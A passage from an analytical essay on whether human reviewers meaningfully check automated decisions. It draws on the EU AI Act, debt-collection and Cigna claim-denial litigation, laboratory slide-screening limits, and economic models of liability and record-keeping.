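| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to understand, question, override and stop the system | The system is still high-risk and the duties remain |

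Under the AI Act, a tool that scores job candidates is still high-risk if a manager takes the final decision, so an organization can't avoid that classification just by naming a reviewer. But most of Article 14 concerns what the overseer is able to do. Even if a maker supplied a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, the ICO's hiring manager could still glance at the candidates marked red and reject them.

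### What a regulator can observe

A regulator has to rely on outward signs that a reviewer paid attention. Authority to reject an output is the easiest sign to claim, because any employer can write it into a job description. An inspector can check whether that authority is real by asking what happens after a reviewer rejects an output. If rejecting it requires a supervisor's approval and a written justification, while accepting it takes one click, reviewers have less freedom to disagree than their employer claims.

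Regulators can also examine training materials. An Austrian court has ruled that organizations must train and instruct reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. Without training, a reviewer may not know what the system gets wrong. But reviewers don't always follow their instructions, as the ICO's hiring manager shows.

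Timing is firmer evidence, at least against an organization. If the log shows that the software blocked an account at 9:00 and a reviewer opened the file at 11:00, the reviewer did not take the decision to block it. If the reviewer opened the file before the block, that proves only that the reviewer had a chance to intervene. The time spent on each case can also be revealing, especially if it was too short to read the file. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome.

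The ICO wants organizations to record how a human was involved. The record is most convincing when it includes information the software did not have, such as a driver's explanation for a series of cancelled rides. A standard statement in every file that the reviewer considered all relevant factors is very weak evidence of human involvement.

The standards differ on how far a reviewer must look beyond the data the software used. The Dutch regulator's final guidance expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), described a civil servant who once assessed a family's finances by visiting their home and now has only an online form, which may be too simple for the family's situation.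 California also expects reviewers to analyze other relevant information. The ICO's draft refers to the data and factors "on which the decision was based", and a reviewer could meet that wording by rereading the same form. The Dutch and Californian versions are better, because a reviewer who has only the software's inputs will struggle to notice what is missing from them.

### Why a low override rate proves little

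The Dutch regulator's draft recommended tracking the override rate, meaning how often a reviewer departs from the machine output, as a simple starting point. A low rate is ambiguous, because a reviewer who rarely or never disagrees with the software may be approving everything unread or may be carefully checking an excellent system.

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overturns, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns by mistake. Then

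override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

The regulator usually sees only the total. Three very different reviewers, each with 1,000 decisions to check, can all have an override rate of 2 percent:

| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overturned | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate machine, careful reviewer | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor machine, passive reviewer | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
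| Poor machine, reviewer who overturns 2 percent at random | 200 | 4 | 16 | 212 |

The first reviewer caught every error, the second missed 90 percent of them, and the third made matters worse. A higher overturn rate would not necessarily be better, since a reviewer could double it by overturning more decisions at random.

The override rate becomes much more useful once the regulator knows how often the machine is wrong. The number of errors reviewers overturn cannot exceed the number of decisions they overturn, so c can be no higher than the override rate divided by e. If 20 percent of outputs are wrong and reviewers overturn 2 percent of all outputs, they catch at most one error in ten. To estimate e, an organization could have someone decide a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's answers. This is harder for decisions such as hiring than for document review, because two competent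 managers may disagree about a candidate, and the organization never learns how a rejected candidate would have performed.

Without an estimate of e, even alarming results are hard to interpret. As an example of the danger of over-relying on risk-assessment systems, Biber cites VioGén, which Spanish authorities used to estimate the risk of repeated domestic violence. Of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attackers, 14 had a rating of low or unspecified risk. The ratings did not identify the danger to these women, but the figures don't establish whether police officers accepted the ratings without question or examined the cases and made the same mistake.

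The same caution applies to SCHUFA. Lenders that refused nearly everyone with a poor score could have been following the score blindly, or could have studied each application and usually agreed with the score. A lender that studied the applications should be able to produce what its staff looked at. Uber could do this for the fourth driver, whom it had interviewed, but not for the other three.

Regulators can learn more by splitting the override rate according to what the machine recommended. Suppose a tool marks 800 candidates red and 200 green, and a manager rejects 60 of the green ones but accepts none of the red ones. The overall override rate is 6 percent, which suggests an active reviewer, but the rate for red candidates is zero. That doesn't prove the manager ignored them, because all 800 might have been unsuitable, but it gives an inspector a reason to open their files.

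## Can review be measured in seconds and quotas?

Employers' computers often record how long a reviewer had a file open and how many files the reviewer approved that day. People suing debt collectors and health insurers in the United States have used such figures to argue that nobody read their files. Federal rules also limit how many cervical smear slides a person may examine in a day.

### A million letters from one lawyer

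Debt collectors like to use lawyers' names because a lawyer's letter suggests that a lawsuit may follow. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids collectors from misleading debtors, for instance by falsely implying that a letter comes from a lawyer.

In 1991 a collection agency sent Christ Clomon six form letters about $9.42 she allegedly owed for magazines. Five were in the name of Philip Jackson, the agency's part-time general counsel. The agency wrote to about a million debtors a year for the magazines' publisher. Its computer filled in each debtor's details, then printed and folded the letters, with a copy of Jackson's signature on those in his name. Jackson had approved the wording and the mailing procedure, but he never saw Clomon's file or any of her letters, including one that told her, "I have told them that they can lawfully undertake collection activity".

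In *Clomon v. Jackson*, Judge Cabranes (1993), writing for the Second Circuit, held that a lawyer's signature on a letter to a debtor implies that the lawyer supervised its sending and formed an opinion about that debtor's case. Jackson, the lawyer, had done neither. The court upheld a $1,000 award to Clomon, the most the law allows beyond a debtor's actual losses.

At one minute per letter, one person would need more than eight years of full-time work to read a million letters, and nobody would pay for that to collect debts of $9.42. Cabranes accepted that mass mailing may be the only practical way to reach so many debtors. But the agency could have sent the same demands in its own name. The law did not require a lawyer to read them, as long as the agency did not pretend that one had.

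### What counts as meaningful involvement

Other federal appeals courts adopted this reasoning, which became known as the requirement of meaningful attorney involvement. In *Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002), a lawyer spent a few seconds checking each account's data for gaps and errors. The Seventh Circuit called this a "veneer" of compliance.

Judges avoided saying how much review would be enough. In 2003 the Second Circuit refused to set a minimum standard, according to New York Legal Ethics' *Second Circuit Orders Discovery on Debt Collection Practices*. The lawyers in that case had signed at least 211 collection letters on the same day as a store customer's. At trial, the judge held that they should at least have read the customer's credit card agreement and the store's file on the debt.

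A later case had the opposite outcome. The law firm Weltman, Weinberg & Reis had mailed 4.2 million demand letters in a little over six years without its lawyers first reviewing individual accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sued the firm, alleging that it had misled debtors. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman*, Judge Nugent (2018) agreed with an advisory jury that the CFPB had not proved its case. He wrote that there is "no specific test" for meaningful involvement. The firm's lawyers had written the letters, vetted the creditors and set the criteria for screening out accounts that should not receive a letter.

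This is hard to reconcile with *Clomon*, because Jackson had also approved the letters and the procedure. Weltman's lawyers worked much more on the process, and the letters carried the firm's name instead of a copy of one lawyer's signature. Still, some debtors may have thought a lawyer had looked at their account. In the regulator's survey, 40 percent of people who saw the firm's letter believed this, compared with 20 percent of those who saw a version describing the firm as "collection services". Nugent did not find the expert who ran it credible.

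### Four seconds

Even at Weltman, a lawyer had to review the account before the firm could sue. At another firm, Pressler and Pressler, a lawyer approved each lawsuit, but did so very quickly.

Daniel Bock had a credit card debt, which the bank sold to a company called Midland. Pressler sued him on Midland's behalf in a New Jersey court, claiming $8,124.55. Software and employees who were not lawyers had prepared the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. They had checked, for example, that Bock was not dead or bankrupt and that the deadline for suing had not passed.

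The only lawyer involved, Ralph Gulko, saw the complaint on one screen and a summary of the data on another. If the two matched and he saw no warnings, he typed "GD", for "good", which added his electronic signature and sent the complaint for filing. Computer records showed that he had Bock's file open for four seconds. He reviewed 673 complaints that day and rejected 10.

In *Bock v. Pressler and Pressler*, Judge McNulty (2014) held that the complaint misled Bock about the lawyer's involvement. He reasoned from New Jersey's version of Rule 11 that a lawyer's signature on a complaint implies that the lawyer has drafted or carefully read it, and has made a reasonable inquiry into whether the facts and the law support it. McNulty did not object to automation, but he wrote that whatever reasonable review may be, "a four-second scan is not it".

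He did not treat time itself as the standard. A four-second review might have mattered less if Gulko had already known what was in the credit card agreement. But nobody at the firm had read that agreement or the contract by which Midland had supposedly bought the debt, even though the complaint began by stating that Midland owned the debt.

The daily total is better evidence than the four seconds, because Gulko could have argued that Bock's file was unusually simple. Reviewing 673 complaints in an eight-hour day leaves about 43 seconds for each, and on some days he reviewed as many as 1,000, which leaves about 29. However he divided his time, he could not have read the contracts behind more than a few of the complaints.

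His ten rejections suggest that his review caught some errors. But the claim on one screen and the summary on the other came from the same data, so comparing them couldn't reveal a mistake in that data. If Midland had sent the wrong balance, the two figures would still have matched.

McNulty found no exception for lawsuits in the statute, but called "by no means frivolous" the arguments that a lawyer's review matters less when the debtor can dispute the claim before a judge. However, the CFPB, which investigated Pressler separately, found that the firm won the vast majority of its cases by default because the debtors did not defend themselves, so for most of them the lawyer's review was the last check on the claim.

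Bock defended himself and settled Midland's claim for $3,000. McNulty's ruling did not depend on whether Bock owed the money, because the firm had misstated its own lawyer's role in the case.

Bock and the firm agreed that his damages were $1,000. The Supreme Court had just stressed that a federal plaintiff needs a concrete injury, so in 2016 the Third Circuit set the judgment aside for McNulty to decide whether Bock had suffered one. McNulty (2017) found that he had, and restored the judgment.

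A debtor with a similar complaint might find it harder to sue now. Orrick (2026), a law firm, describes a suit over a misleading collection letter that a court dismissed more than six years after the parties first settled it. Under Third Circuit precedent, a person who receives a misleading statement, or is even confused by it, has no right to sue unless it leads to some further consequence. Bock had a stronger case because the firm he complained about had taken him to court.

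In 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that lawyers at the debt-collection firm Pressler & Pressler generally spent less than a few minutes on a case before suing, and sometimes less than 30 seconds. It ordered the firm and two of its partners to pay a $1 million penalty. Before suing, they must obtain and review documents showing that the particular debt is accurate and enforceable, and the firm must keep an electronic record of its procedures. The CFPB used the short review times as evidence, but its order specifies what the firm must read.

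### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The health insurer Cigna uses software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to compare the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. The software flags claims for treatments that Cigna's rules do not cover for that diagnosis, and a company doctor signs the denials. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) quoted a former Cigna doctor who said, "We literally click and submit". They reported that over two months in 2022 the company's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

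At an average of 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. Doctors might have studied some files and signed the rest in bulk, but spending just two minutes on one claim in every hundred would have left no time for the other 99.

Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna responded that the lawsuit rests on a misunderstanding of PxDx, as Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The company says that the review happens only after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna denies a claim. It describes PxDx as a simple, industry-standard process for common and relatively cheap tests and treatments, and says that neither AI nor an algorithm powers it.

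These points concern how much harm PxDx does, but the patients also accuse Cigna of breaking the terms of their insurance plans, which said a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had followed the plans because its doctors controlled the software. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading of the plans at the end of March 2025. In his view, a plan that requires a medical director to decide does not let software decide while a doctor merely "pushes the button".

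He was ruling on Cigna's request to dismiss the case, so he did not decide whether the 1.2-second figure was correct. He let the patients pursue their claim that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans properly. But he dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits and allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also held that three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx, because they had no evidence to counter a Cigna medical officer's sworn statement that it played no part in their denials.

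*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) still listed two of the patients as plaintiffs in August 2026. In it, both sides asked the judge to give them until March 2027 to argue whether the two can represent other patients. The existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, some of which it had found through technology-assisted review. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

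California has since tightened its law. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI and other software when they review care, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers reviews before and after treatment. It also covers any "software tool", so an insurer would not escape it by showing that its system is not AI.

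SB 1120 sets no minimum time, but nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. A harder case would be a doctor who opens the file, looks at a summary for 40 seconds and agrees with the software. An insurer might also argue that the law doesn't apply to a mismatch between a bill and a diagnosis, because that is a billing matter and not a question of medical necessity. And many large employers pay for their workers' health care themselves, so state insurance law largely doesn't apply to their plans.

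### How much may someone else sort first?

Pressler's staff and Cigna's software had sorted the cases before a lawyer or doctor saw them. Two Florida rulings on red-light cameras directly addressed how much of this sorting the law allows.

*City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014) concerned traffic cameras run by a private company. The company's employees reviewed the images and sent the city those that seemed to show a violation. An officer then clicked to accept or reject each one. If the officer accepted it, the company produced a ticket with the officer's electronic signature and mailed it to the car's owner. Florida law allows only officers to issue these tickets. A state appeals court held that the city had in effect handed this power to the company, and upheld the dismissal of Eric Arem's ticket.

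In *Jimenez v. State* (2018), the Florida Supreme Court took the opposite view of a similar system in Aventura. The statute expressly lets a city's agent review the images before an officer issues a ticket, so the court held that a company may sort them under the city's written guidelines as long as the officer, not the company, decides whether there is probable cause to believe the driver broke the law. Aventura's guidelines required the company to pass doubtful cases to the police.

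*Jimenez* is the better decision, because no driver suffers if the company wrongly discards an image, and the officer can still reject an image the company wrongly forwards. The company's sorting also leaves the officer fewer images to look at and more time for each. Sorting by the hiring tool in the ICO's case study was more dangerous, because the manager barely looked at the candidates it marked down.

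An officer may need only seconds to see whether a car crossed the line after the light turned red, because all the evidence is in a few photographs and a short video. Gulko's evidence was in contracts he had never opened. A minimum review time that suited one task would make no sense for the other.

### One hundred slides a day

Cervical smears are similar enough for regulators to set a numerical standard for reviewing them. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory worker trained to recognize abnormal cells, searches each slide under a microscope. A slide can hold tens of thousands of cells, and only a few may be abnormal. Most smears are normal, so a tired or hurried reader who reports every slide as negative will usually be right.

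In November 1987 the reporter Walt Bogdanich described in the *Wall Street Journal* how overworked technicians were missing cancers. Some laboratories paid them by the slide, and some technicians read several times as many slides as experts recommended. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. The resulting federal rules include these requirements:

- Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting work at every laboratory, or spend less than eight hours on those 100. People who read slides for only part of the day have a proportionally lower limit, so four hours allows 50.
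- A supervisor must set a personal limit for each reader, based on the reader's accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months. Laboratories may not treat 100 as a target.
- A second qualified person must rescreen at least 10 percent of the cases that cytotechnologists read as negative, including some from women at higher risk, before the laboratory reports those results.
- When a smear shows a serious abnormality, the laboratory must look again at the woman's negative smears from the previous five years.

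One hundred slides in eight hours works out at 4.8 minutes per slide.

Many laboratories now use computer imaging, in which software scans the slide and picks out the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. One widely used system shows the cytotechnologist 22 areas. If these look normal, the cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative without searching the rest of it. Federal regulators count a slide as half if the reader looks only at the selected areas, as one if the reader searches the whole slide, and as one and a half if the reader does both. Someone who looks at the selected areas of 120 slides and then also searches 20 of them in full has used

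100 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5 = 80 slides

of the daily limit. A reader who never searched a whole slide could report on 200 a day, at 2.4 minutes each.

Findings on slide screening support having a daily ceiling but suggest that the legal one is too high for screening done with imaging. In 2010 Tarik Elsheikh and his colleagues published an experiment with only three cytotechnologists, *Increasing cytotechnologist workload above 100 slides per day using the ThinPrep imaging system leads to significant reductions in screening accuracy*. An expert group of the American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories using imaging average no more than 70 slides a day per reader, by the federal method of counting.

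It is much harder to show that the federal limits saved lives. American deaths from cervical cancer had been falling for decades before the rules took effect in 1992. Laboratories later adopted better ways of preparing slides and began testing for the virus that causes the disease, so death rates can't isolate the effect of the limits.

The effect of rescreening is easier to estimate. Suppose a cytotechnologist reads 10,000 smears in a year and misses 100 of the 500 abnormal ones. The laboratory then has 9,600 negative results. Rescreening a random 10 percent of them covers 960 smears, including about 10 of the 100 missed ones. Even if the second reader spots all 10, the laboratory will send out 90 wrong results. Choosing more smears from high-risk women catches more of the errors, but most still go undetected.

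Rescreening may do more good by identifying poor readers, but a supervisor could struggle to do that even after a whole year. Suppose one reader misses one abnormal smear in five, or 100 over the year, and another misses one in ten, or 50. A 10% sample would include about 10 of the first reader's misses and 5 of the second's, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

### Minimum times and maximum volumes

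A short review time can prove that nobody read a file, but a reviewer can also leave a file open for a long time without reading it. If a court required lawyers to spend at least two minutes on each complaint, a firm could program its screens to stay open for two minutes while the lawyer answered email, and its records would still show that it had complied.

With a two-minute minimum per complaint, Gulko would have needed more than 22 hours to approve 673 complaints, so the firm would have had to file fewer or hire more lawyers. The minimum works only if a reviewer must finish one file before opening the next. Otherwise a lawyer could open 50 files at once and let the two minutes run on all of them together.

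A ceiling on volume achieves the same thing more directly. It makes careful reading possible, though it doesn't guarantee it, and it removes most of the reward for rushing. A cytotechnologist paid by the slide earns nothing extra by reaching the 100-slide limit sooner, and can't lawfully leave early either, because the 100 slides must take at least eight hours. The ceiling is also fairly easy to enforce, since an inspector can count slides without judging how well anyone read them.

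Limiting how many cases each reviewer handles costs money. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Suppose a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, so each review costs $12.50. If the typical claim is worth $100 and one denial in 20 is wrong, a perfect review prevents an average loss of only $5, so Hand's formula does not require it. An insurer in that position could reasonably pay small claims without review or ask to automate them openly, but promising patients a doctor's decision and then allowing 1.2 seconds for it would be unreasonable.

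A ceiling on review speed also constrains the employer, who usually sets the pace. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her...* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed requests for Cigna after its nurses had prepared the files. She found errors such as the wrong body part or disease. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. Day corrected the error, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. Cigna was timing its doctors, and she says her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job.

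## Why might liability produce evidence of checking instead of checking?

A court can see the outcome of a case and the reviewer's records, but not how much attention the reviewer paid. A reviewer who wants to avoid liability can read more carefully, which reduces errors, or keep better records, which makes lawsuits easier to defend. Economic models of jobs in which only part of the work can be measured suggest that reviewers will often choose better record-keeping.

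### What a check is worth to the reviewer

In the earlier example of Hand's formula, one output in 200 is wrong, each error does $20,000 of harm, and a $10 check catches 80 percent of errors. The check prevents $80 of expected harm per output, so a reasonable reviewer would make it. But many victims never discover the error, cannot prove it or decide not to sue. Suppose only one missed error in 20 leads to a successful claim. A reviewer who checks nothing then expects to pay

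1/200 × 1/20 × $20,000 = $5 per output

The check removes 80 percent of that liability, or $4, but costs $10. Suppose the reviewer can also spend 50 cents to log the review as done, which halves the chance of losing a claim.

| What the reviewer does | Cost of the work | Expected liability | Total cost to the reviewer | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $100 |
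| Logs only | $0.50 | $2.50 | $3.00 | $100 |
| Checks only | $10.00 | $1.00 | $11.00 | $20 |
| Checks and logs | $10.50 | $0.50 | $11.00 | $20 |

A reviewer who cares only about money will keep a log but not check. The log also makes checking less attractive, because once it has cut the expected liability to $2.50, a check saves the reviewer only $2 instead of $4.

More frequent claims or cheaper checks can reverse the result. Without logs, checking would pay for itself once more than one in eight missed errors led to a successful claim. If logs halve the chance of losing, the rate before that reduction must exceed one in four. A reviewer who already logs would also check if checking cost less than $2, perhaps because the software displayed the source document beside each output.

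If courts gave logs no weight, the logging would end, but that alone would not lead to checking, because a $10 check would still save only $4. If claims were somewhat more common, the weight courts give logs would determine whether a check is worth its cost. When one missed error in five leads to a successful claim, a check saves $16 if logs count for nothing, but only $8 if logs halve the chance of losing.

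### When only part of a job is measurable

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a similar problem between employers and workers. One of their examples is paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina geography teacher who gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

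In their model, a worker divides time between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. An hour on either task is equally tiring, and the worker will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, the worker spends all of the time on it, because the other task earns no extra money. If the job is worthless without the other task, the employer does better to pay a fixed wage and no bonus.

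Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. A builder who hurried to earn the bonus might take less care over details that the homeowner can't easily measure.

A reviewer's essential task is reading, which nobody can measure, whereas logging is easy to measure. If a court treats a log as evidence of care, it rewards logging much as an employer's bonus would.

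The model's extreme result depends on the assumption that time spent on one task comes entirely out of the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. For a worker who does not mind financial risk, and with records as the measured task, it comes to

best reward for records = R − d × V

Suppose one more minute of record-keeping is worth $1 in itself and one more minute of reading is worth $8. If each extra minute of record-keeping displaces half a minute of reading, the best reward for it is $1 − 0.5 × $8 = −$3, so whoever sets the rules should discourage records. If writing down reasons instead leads the reviewer to read for an extra quarter of a minute, the best reward is $1 + 0.25 × $8 = $3, which is more than the $1 the record-keeping is worth in itself.

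A court that accepts records as evidence of review therefore needs to know whether keeping them takes time away from reading or prompts reviewers to read. A 50-cent log entry takes almost no time away from reading, but in the earlier example it did harm by reducing what the reviewer stood to lose from an error.

The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from business. For instance, electronics companies were more likely to use their own salespeople instead of independent agents when it was hard to measure what each person sold. This supports the idea that measurement affects how firms organize work, but it does not show how reviewers respond to lawsuits.

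### When nobody knows how much care is enough

Reviewers seldom know in advance how much checking a court will require. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, found that such uncertainty can lead people to take too little care or too much. Someone who takes too little care may escape liability, which weakens the reason to be careful. But a little more care also reduces the chance of being liable at all, and a person who is liable usually has to pay for the whole loss. Extra care can therefore be worth more to the defendant than to society.

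Suppose every victim sues, and one more minute of checking would reduce the expected harm from $20 to $18. The minute is worth $2 to society. Its value to the reviewer depends on how much it improves the reviewer's chances in court:

| Chance that the court finds the reviewer liable | Expected liability without the extra minute | Expected liability with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 50% to 40% | $10.00 | $7.20 | $2.80 |
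| Falls from 50% to 49% | $10.00 | $8.82 | $1.18 |

At $2.50, the minute costs more than the harm it prevents, but the reviewer in the first row will still spend it. The reviewer in the second row will not spend the minute at $1.50, although it is worth spending at that price.

In Calfee and Craswell's notation, people take too much care when

F′ × L > (1 − F) × L′

L is the expected harm at the ideal level of care, and F is the chance of being liable at that level. L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise as a person becomes less careful. People can take too much or too little care even if courts are equally likely to set the standard too high or too low. Too little care is most likely when the ideal level of care would almost eliminate the risk, because the defendant then has little liability left to escape. People who dislike risk tend to take too much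 care.

Defendants no longer have an incentive to take too much care if they pay only for the additional harm their carelessness caused. Causation rules sometimes have a similar effect on reviewers, because a patient recovers nothing without showing that a proper check would have caught the error.

One remedy for rare punishment is to make the punishment larger, an idea Calfee and Craswell trace to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. If only one missed error in 20 leads to a successful claim, a court could multiply the damages by 20. The $10 check would then save the reviewer $80, or $40 after logging, so the reviewer would make it. But Calfee and Craswell show that this multiplier is too large when defendants pay for the whole loss, because those defendants already have an added reason to be careful. Ordinary negligence damages compensate the victim and include no multiplier.

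Their model includes only one kind of care, and the court can observe it. If the court can observe records more easily than reading, the same reviewer could put too much effort into records and too little into reading. For example, a ten-second note might improve the reviewer's chances in court more than five minutes of reading that leaves no trace.

A clearer standard might encourage actual checking. The law review article *Probabilistic Compliance* finds that people tend to take more compliant positions when the law is clearer. But a standard that is clear only about paperwork may just produce more complete paperwork.

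### How cautious practice becomes the next standard

Uncertainty can also change the standard itself. *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* (Gibson, 2008) describes a doctor who examines a swollen lymph node and is almost certain that it is only infected. She orders an ultrasound she considers wasteful, because a jury might blame her if the node turned out to be cancerous. If enough colleagues do the same, the ultrasound becomes common practice, and a doctor who omits it may be negligent. A doctor who wants a margin of safety then has to order a biopsy as well, and the process can repeat.

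Gibson calls this doctrinal feedback. It occurs only when courts base the legal standard on what people do and people consistently depart from what the standard requires. He concedes that if nothing else shaped negligence law, "we would all be wearing bubble wrap and driving two miles per hour". In most trades, a court can stop the process by weighing a precaution's costs and benefits itself, as Judge Hand did in the tug case. Medicine is more vulnerable to feedback because courts have deferred heavily to doctors' customs, though that deference has weakened since Gibson wrote.

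Courts can also be wrong about what the custom is. Gibson cites a study suggesting that, contrary to the undisputed testimony in *Helling*, many ophthalmologists were already testing younger patients for glaucoma.

Review records could develop in the way Gibson describes if one hospital requires doctors to write a sentence explaining why they agreed with the software. Other hospitals copy the rule, an expert witness testifies that competent hospitals have it, and a cautious hospital then adds a second signature. Gibson notes that feedback can also lower a standard when people consistently take less care than it requires. If most reviewers skim, an expert can truthfully testify that competent reviewers skim, so the standard could come to require less reading even as it requires more paperwork.

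Mammography software became customary despite little evidence of benefit. It fits this account only in part, because Medicare payments gave clinics a reason to adopt it besides fear of lawsuits.

### Procedures as proof

Judges sometimes accept an organization's procedures as proof that it obeyed the law. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analyzed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to treat the existence of grievance procedures, formal evaluations and policies against harassment as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman and colleagues call this legal endogeneity, because the organizations that a law regulates help define what counts as obeying it.

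Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little power and when they had to rule on something about the employer that they could not observe. Both conditions are common in disputes over human review. A rejected borrower usually has far fewer resources than the bank, and no judge can observe how carefully an employee considered the application. The Dutch court that first heard the Uber drivers' case deferred, though the appeal court did not.

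The study covers one area of American law up to 1999, so it does not show how judges treat review of machine output today. A procedure that works can be good evidence. Edelman and colleagues object to judges who accept the procedure as compliance even when the employer's actions were discriminatory.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued more broadly that organizations reorganize their work so that it produces something for auditors to examine. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, he described how auditing had grown rapidly in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to medicine, technology and teaching.

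In a later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), Power looked at the people who produce these records. They may know that the records oversimplify their work, but with repetition they come to treat them as the facts about how well they perform. They then extend the records to new areas without any regulator requiring it. Unlike the reviewer in the economic example, who knows that logging is not checking, a reviewer of this kind might sincerely believe that a complete log means a thorough review.

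Power's argument is harder to test than Edelman's. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he says his critics mainly object that he concentrated on the UK, chose cases that already fitted the theory, and never explained how the effects persist. His later work on audit trails answers only the last objection in any detail. He also rejects the idea that auditing is always harmful, because records can make an organization consider something it would otherwise overlook. For example, a hospital that has never counted how often its doctors overrule the software may not notice if they stop.

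### Why a reviewer might check anyway

Most reviewers care about more than their own liability. In the first example, a reviewer who already logs loses $8 by checking, because the check costs $10 and saves the reviewer $2, but it spares other people $80 of harm. A reviewer who values other people's losses at more than ten cents on the dollar will check. Professional pride or the fear of losing a client could have the same effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that people do some work without a bonus.

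Large organizations can also learn where errors occur. Suppose a hospital discovers that a tenth of its software's outputs contain 60 percent of the errors. Three percent of those outputs are wrong, so the expected liability on each is $30, or $15 with a log. A $10 check removes $12 of the $15, so the hospital saves money by checking these outputs even when it logs them. A single doctor who sees a few errors a year might never discover the pattern.

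Insurers see many claims, and can charge careless clients more or advise them on which outputs to check. But an insurer saves money whenever it pays out less, whether its clients make fewer errors or win more lawsuits. It therefore has reason to encourage record-keeping almost everywhere, but checking only where it costs little.

Courts sometimes look past the paperwork to how a review was done, as they did with the debt-collection lawyer's four-second review, so a false log is risky. Suppose a log entry made without reading the file halves the chance of losing if nobody investigates, but doubles it if the victim's lawyer can prove that the reviewer never read the file. The entry stops being worth 50 cents once lawyers can prove this in slightly more than a quarter of cases. At the original rate of claims, however, the reviewer's cheapest choice is then to neither check nor log, because a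 check still costs more than it saves.

### Deferring to a better machine

Reviewers can also protect themselves by agreeing with the machine. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that malpractice law could push doctors to do this. Once software diagnoses a disease more accurately than doctors do, a doctor who does not use it could be negligent, because a competent doctor would. At first, a doctor and a machine together may do better than either alone, because they make different mistakes. As the software improves, a doctor who overrules it takes a growing legal risk, and a hospital has less reason to pay for the doctor's opinion. Mock jurors' tendency to blame doctors who wrongly disagreed with AI is consistent with this argument.

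If the software is better than doctors at diagnosis, deferring to it may save lives, and a rule that protected every override could lead to some deaths. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau are more worried about the long run. If most of the diagnoses in medical databases eventually come from machines, later systems will learn from machine output that human doctors find difficult to audit or understand. Treatments also often work less well in ordinary practice than in early tests, and doctors who no longer make diagnoses themselves may be slow to notice. Care could then get worse even if every doctor met the legal standard by following the best available tool.

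They propose changing the standard of care to require that doctors continue to take a meaningful part in diagnosis. That could preserve skills that no single hospital has enough reason to pay for. But a court could more easily confirm that a doctor had signed the diagnosis than that the doctor had thought about it. Unless the court could also test the doctor's contribution, a hospital that wanted only to avoid liability could meet the requirement with a signature.

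## Do people check better when they can be held to account?

If liability makes people check machine output more carefully, reviewers who expect to answer for their mistakes should catch more errors than those who do not. Psychologists began testing this in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. They counted omission errors, in which a person missed a problem that the machine did not report, and commission errors, in which a person followed a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it.

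In a NASA-funded study that Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students each made eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required a button press. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

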